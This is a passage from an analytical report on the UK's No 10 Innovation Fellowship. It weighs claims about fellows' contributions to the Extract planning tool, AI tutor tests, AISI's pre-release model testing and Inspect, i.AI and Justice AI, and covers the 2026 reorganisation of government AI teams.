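| Document | Number tested | Estimated share of good drafts | Good in all three test runs |
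|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 211 | 81–89% | 79% |
| Article 4 directions | 80 | 40–58% | 39% |
| Tree preservation orders | 122 | 58–72% | 56% |

Many of the errors come from older maps and from rural maps with few landmarks. i.AI concluded that about two-thirds of drafts would need only minor edits, and that Extract was "not suitable to be an automated solution". Officers in an earlier round of testing were less satisfied. According to Digital Land's *Meetings and partings*, few liked the AI's shapes enough to use them, and many redrew them.

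Extract produces a draft in about two minutes, but checking it takes longer. i.AI estimated that the tool would roughly halve the total time, so a council with 600 documents would need about 260 hours instead of 515. Boring Magic had earlier given a more favourable figure of under 15 minutes for a task that used to take one to two hours. That figure is consistent with many of the good drafts but doesn't account for the bad ones.

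i.AI had low confidence in its own estimate, which came from watching a small number of users in test conditions. The saving could be larger, because i.AI assumed that a poor draft saves no time at all. It could also be smaller, because the test documents had already been digitised and the remaining ones may be harder.

If i.AI is right, Extract could save councils at most 60,000 to 80,000 hours on the records still missing from the national planning data platform. That would be a useful one-off saving, equal to about 35 to 50 years of work for one person.

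Extract digitises old records and does not assess applications, so it won't do much by itself about late planning decisions, the problem Mulgrew used to introduce it. The government is trying out a separate tool for assessing applications, under an £8.2 million contract with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and Faculty. Mulgrew's figure of one application in five decided on time also needs correcting. The talk's editors point out that it matches major applications in England in the summer of 2025, of which councils decided 19% within the statutory 13 weeks. The figure was 90% when extensions agreed by the parties were counted.

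Extract also took much longer than two weeks. Councils had to help test it, and MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026) credits 34 planning authorities with making it possible. i.AI opened it to every council in England on 4 June 2026, 19 months after Boring Magic says work began. i.AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* reports that more than 120 councils have since used it. That is about a third of the 348 authorities that the government expects to publish planning data.

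Extract was one of the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of projects meant to show what AI could do for public services. GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) concluded that departments could pilot AI well but that expanding the pilots was "slow and resource intensive". Teams had trouble proving value early, buying what they needed and getting their data ready. A fast engineer can help with some of these problems, but a working prototype built in a fortnight may still be a year or more from general use.

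### Testing AI tutors with teachers instead of pupils

The government hopes AI tutors could give poorer children the kind of help that richer families buy. Mulgrew said his team was working on safeguards and testing leading AI models for use in classrooms. One test measured cognitive load, the mental effort a tutor requires of a pupil. In the first round, about 70 teachers acted as their own pupils.

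Having teachers pretend to be pupils is a sensible way to start testing AI tutors, because teachers know the mistakes and awkward questions that children come up with, and no child has to use an unsafe tutor. But a teacher pretending to be a bored 14-year-old isn't bored and already knows the lesson, so these tests can show whether a tutor behaves safely and explains things at the right level, but not whether pupils learn more or keep using it. A questioner whose company makes AI tutors said that motivation was the real problem, and Mulgrew replied that his team had not yet done much on whether pupils would use them.

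As with Extract, the fellows' contribution is unclear. i.AI's *Building better education* presents the tests as joint work by i.AI and the Department for Education, without mentioning fellows. Mulgrew described the tests as guardrails to help schools choose products. i.AI has the narrower aim of making sure the technology meets minimum standards before trials begin, and does not yet intend the results to guide schools.

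The work has since grown. Booth reported in *Randstad returns* that the government gave the recruitment company Randstad a two-month contract worth £900,000 to find hundreds of teachers to help. Becky Francis, head of the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds research on what works in schools, has said the evidence on AI provision is "in its infancy". The Department for Education plans trials in real classrooms, which would answer the questions that role-play can't, but they will be slow and expensive. The Randstad contract is worth over 150 times the salary cost of building the statute-book tool, and careful testing of the other 10DS tools might also cost far more than paying the engineers who built them.

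## Fellows in the UK's AI bodies, and whether the gains last

A fellow who builds a tool and leaves after a year may have little lasting effect, because somebody else has to maintain the tool. The organisers therefore also point to teams that fellows have helped to set up. In his 2026 talk, Mulgrew described the programme's links with three of them: the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025; i.AI; and Justice AI, a newer team in the Ministry of Justice.

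### Testing AI models before release

AISI tests whether the most capable AI models could help people do serious harm, for example by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Testing before release is more useful than testing afterwards, because the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back.

A fellow worked on AISI's first test of this kind. Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, wrote in a testimonial for the fellowship that the fellow led AISI's work on "the world's first pre-deployment testing of a frontier AI system". Mulgrew made a weaker claim to Government Transformation in 2024, saying that a fellow spent half the time playing "a leading role" in the test and the other half on the health tool that was going to clinical trial.

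If the two men meant the same person, the fellow may have led only one part of the test. Ilott placed the fellow in AISI's cyber team, but the institute also tests models on chemistry and biology, and tests their safeguards and how well they act by themselves. Ilott ran the institute, so he was well placed to know, but he too was writing for a page meant to attract applicants.

The test probably took place in the winter of 2023–24. AISI launched in November 2023, and Hogarth announced in the *Third progress report* in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* that May, he wrote that it had tested a frontier model before deployment, as the Chancellor had announced in the Budget, but he did not name the model.

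The government is still reluctant to discuss individual tests. An MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unless outsiders know which model was tested, they can't find out what the fellow's tests showed or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

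Ilott's phrase "world's first" presumably means the first pre-release test by a government, since OpenAI let outside researchers test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023.

Ilott also credited the fellow with a project on spearphishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular person, and with adding several university-level "capture the flag" tasks to AISI's tests. In these tasks, a player breaks into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text. A model that solves more of them than its predecessor may also be more useful to a real attacker.

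This work became part of a much larger operation. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. It used automated tests, had specialists question the models in depth, and ran trials to see whether AI helped novices complete potentially harmful tasks. They stressed that the institute never endorses a model as safe and keeps some results secret because they are sensitive.

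Mulgrew said that "a couple of" fellows joined AISI at the start and helped set up its cybersecurity work. The institute had recruited 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May, so two fellows would have been less than a tenth of the team. Two good people can matter a lot in a new organisation's first months, but AISI would almost certainly have existed without them. It had also hired its research directors from places such as Google DeepMind and Oxford University, so the government had other ways to attract leading AI researchers.

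### Inspect

Mulgrew also said that one of these early fellows, Harry Coppock, led work on Inspect, AISI's free software for testing AI models. A tester chooses a model, gives it a set of tasks and defines what counts as success. Inspect runs the tasks, records what the model does and scores the results.

Some tests are simple lists of questions. Others involve agents, AI systems that can use software tools and take many steps without a person directing each one. For a capture-the-flag task, a tester can put the agent in a sealed-off virtual computer so that it can try to break in without endangering a real network. Inspect is a more general tool than this, though Mulgrew described it mainly as this kind of safe environment.

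With shared software, AISI can give each new model the same test, and researchers elsewhere can repeat it. AISI released Inspect to the public on 10 May 2024. By that November, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it, and AISI was releasing dozens of ready-made tests for it. If Mulgrew is right about Coppock, Inspect is probably the most widely used thing a fellow has worked on.

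AISI's accounts of Inspect from 2024 name no individual developers, so they neither confirm nor contradict Coppock. "Led on" could mean that he started the project, managed it for a while or took charge of the part for agents. No 10 had some connection with this area, since the announcement of Inspect's release, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), included a plan for AISI, i.AI and No 10 to bring people together to develop other open-source safety tools.

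Coppock was not one of the seven fellows the government introduced in 2021. If he joined AISI "from day one", as Mulgrew said, he must have come through a later round, which is further evidence that the second round took place in 2023.

### Who founded i.AI

Mulgrew called i.AI "essentially a spin-out of our program" and said that fellows made up most of its original technical team. The claim about the team is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Writing as the unit's head of strategy, Bew (2024) said in *Welcome to the i.AI* that it began with 30 technical experts. But the fellowship had recruited only 14 people by July 2024, eight months after i.AI began. Seven of those had started in 2021, and at least two others seem to have gone to AISI.

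| Fellows who might have joined i.AI | Number | Largest team in which they would be a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Every fellow recruited by July 2024 | 14 | 27 |
| All except two at AISI | 12 | 23 |
| Only those recruited after 2021, except two at AISI | 5 | 9 |

Even if every fellow had joined i.AI, they would have been a minority of its original 30 employees. Mulgrew may have been thinking of a smaller group of engineers who started before the rest. Five fellows in a group of eight or nine would fit both his account and Bew's. Trendall (2024), in *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT*, described the original 30 only as employees, so some may not have been engineers.

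The new i.AI may also have taken staff from an earlier team with the same abbreviation, the Incubator for Automation and Innovation. The Cabinet Office set up that team in 2022, and it built quick prototypes for civil servants. According to its *About us* page, its projects included a tool for checking whether members of the public were eligible for a government scheme. It is unclear whether its developers moved to the new i.AI, but if they did, fellows would have made up a smaller share of the staff.

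i.AI is more accurately described as a spin-out of 10DS. Laura Gilbert created i.AI in 2023 while running 10DS, and directed it until January 2025, according to OpenUK. In July 2024 Bew promised that i.AI's blog would report on early projects, including some from the No 10 fellows.

i.AI kept growing after it left Downing Street. It had 43 staff in September 2024 and a target of 70. While it was still in DSIT, it reported on its *About us* page that it had about 60, most of them from outside the civil service. So it has lasted longer than many government experiments, and it has continued to hire outsiders without relying on the fellowship for all of them.

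### Justice AI

Mulgrew said that calling Justice AI a spin-off from the fellowship would give the programme "way too much credit", but a former fellow, Dan James, founded it. He is almost certainly the Daniel James who joined the Joint Biosecurity Centre in the first cohort. If so, a bioinformatics specialist who came for a year in 2021 was still in government in 2026, running an AI team.

The Ministry of Justice won a bid for a fellow in 2021, but the government did not name one for its project. Justice AI later gave the ministry something like what it had wanted, though much less directly.

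The team sends engineers into prisons and other parts of the justice system, where they work alongside prison and parole officers. Mulgrew said most of the work is keeping drugs out of prisons, speeding up manual processes, and improving safety and security. The engineers include at least one current fellow, Will, who had dropped out of Harvard and taken a company through Y Combinator, an American start-up programme. By his second week he was outside Wandsworth prison in London with a set of keys.

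It's a good recruiting story, and an engineer who has walked round a prison should build better tools for it than one who hasn't. But Mulgrew gave no results. If Justice AI has a tool for finding drugs, the ministry could introduce it in some prisons before others and compare how many searches find something. Drug finds alone would be a poor measure, because they rise both when officers search better and when more drugs enter the prison.

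### Whether fellows stay

Most fellows "end up staying", according to Government Transformation's 2024 article about Mulgrew's work. In a 2026 talk, Mulgrew said that they tend not to leave and some set up their own teams. James has done both, but neither source includes figures for the other fellows.

The 2024 article was also published too early to show much about the newer fellows, since anyone who joined that year would still have been on a first term or a short extension. "Staying" could mean another six months in 10DS, a job at i.AI or a permanent career in the civil service. Only the last would do much to address Dave Penman's complaint that government fails to keep skilled people.

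Mulgrew promises more than the official terms offer. According to the No10 Innovation Fellowship, a fellowship does not automatically lead to a permanent post, though the organisers hope many fellows will apply for senior jobs. Those who do may have to accept ordinary civil service pay, which could mean a large cut for the best-paid fellows.

The organisers could easily settle this by publishing how many fellows from each year were still in the public sector one, two and three years after their terms ended, since there are so few to track. Knowing what jobs the others took would also help, because a fellow who returns to a university and keeps advising the government is a smaller loss than one who stops working with it entirely.

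Open-source software such as Inspect remains useful after a fellow leaves, because anyone can keep using and improving it. The benefits of a fellow's advice are less likely to last. Mary Kunnenkeril, deputy head of the No 10 unit that deals with business, wrote in another testimonial that a fellow had improved the unit's thinking on AI adoption and given it more credibility in technical conversations with company bosses. The unit loses most of that credibility when the fellow goes, although Kunnenkeril said her team had also learned from the experience.

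### A small team in a large civil service

The fellowship is tiny compared with the organisation it is meant to change. The official civil service headcount is over half a million, though Mulgrew put it at about 400,000. Even if 10DS reached the 20 fellows that Sylvester reported it planned for 2025, there would be one for every 25,000 civil servants.

A few engineers can still have a large effect if enough people use what they build. If there are 400,000 civil servants, as Mulgrew says, a tool that saved each of them five minutes in a 37-hour week would free as much time as 900 full-time staff work. So he wants to spend the next year or two on tasks that many public servants share, such as transcribing conversations and handling calls at the tax and benefits offices. But most of the difficulty is in getting hundreds of thousands of people to use a tool, and 20 engineers can't train them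 all or connect the tool to every department's old systems.

Mulgrew accepts this. When asked how his approach could scale, he said that fellows founding new teams would not be enough to change government, except perhaps over a very long time. In his view, the rest of government would have to change how it operates, and the fellowship is "a proof point" for that change.

Some of what 10DS does would be difficult to copy. No 10 can put its authority behind one small team, but if every department had a team with the same backing, officials would soon stop giving any of them special treatment. Departments would also compete for the same engineers, and pay would rise. So even if 10DS succeeds, the whole model may not work everywhere. Putting engineers beside the people who will use their tools should be easier to copy, and Justice AI already does this from inside an ordinary department.

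### The July 2026 reorganisation

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and reorganised the centre of government within days. His government created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which contains No 10, a new Manchester branch called No 10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister and cabinet. Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, leads it. The Institute for Government's commission on the centre of government had recommended such an office in 2024, and the think tank's chief executive called the decision "long overdue" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

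The new office also contains the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) makes the Taskforce responsible for the government's AI strategy and for the use of AI across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Narayan leads it as minister, and Ilott became its senior official in August.

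Burnham also broke up DSIT, which had housed both AISI and i.AI, and divided its work among three departments. The government's July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, confirmed that GDS would go to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). i.AI had been part of GDS since January 2025. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that GDS co-founder Tom Loosemore said i.AI would come under DCMS too.

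| Team | Before July 2026 | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | DSIT | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| i.AI | GDS, within DSIT | DCMS, according to Loosemore |
| Justice AI | Ministry of Justice | No move announced in the fact sheet |
| 10DS, including the fellowship | No 10 | No separate move announced; No 10 is part of the new office |

AISI has gained from the changes. It is closer to the Prime Minister, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October. But it has lost its full-time chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. As the Cabinet Office had announced, she stepped back from both jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the Taskforce.

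The outlook for i.AI is worse. DCMS would be its third home in less than three years, after the centre of government and DSIT. Ball wrote that in its early years GDS relied on the Cabinet Office's power to win over reluctant departments, and that DCMS has traditionally had little political clout. This may be a problem for i.AI too, because it needs other departments to adopt its tools, and the Taskforce responsible for AI adoption is now in a different part of government. Angela Hilton, a former GDS product lead quoted by The Stack, warned that moving between departments takes time, costs money and "massively impacts delivery".

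Neither the fact sheet nor the Taskforce announcement covers the future of Number 10 Data Science (10DS) or the fellowship. 10DS has probably moved into the new office along with the rest of No 10. It was recruiting AI engineers that summer, which suggests that ministers were not planning to close it. The fellowship is less secure, because its special terms came from a bargain with ministers in the previous government. The Taskforce could take it over, copy its methods or compete with it for engineers. Ilott, who wrote "We're lucky to have them!" of the fellow at AISI after seeing their work at first hand, will probably have some say in that.
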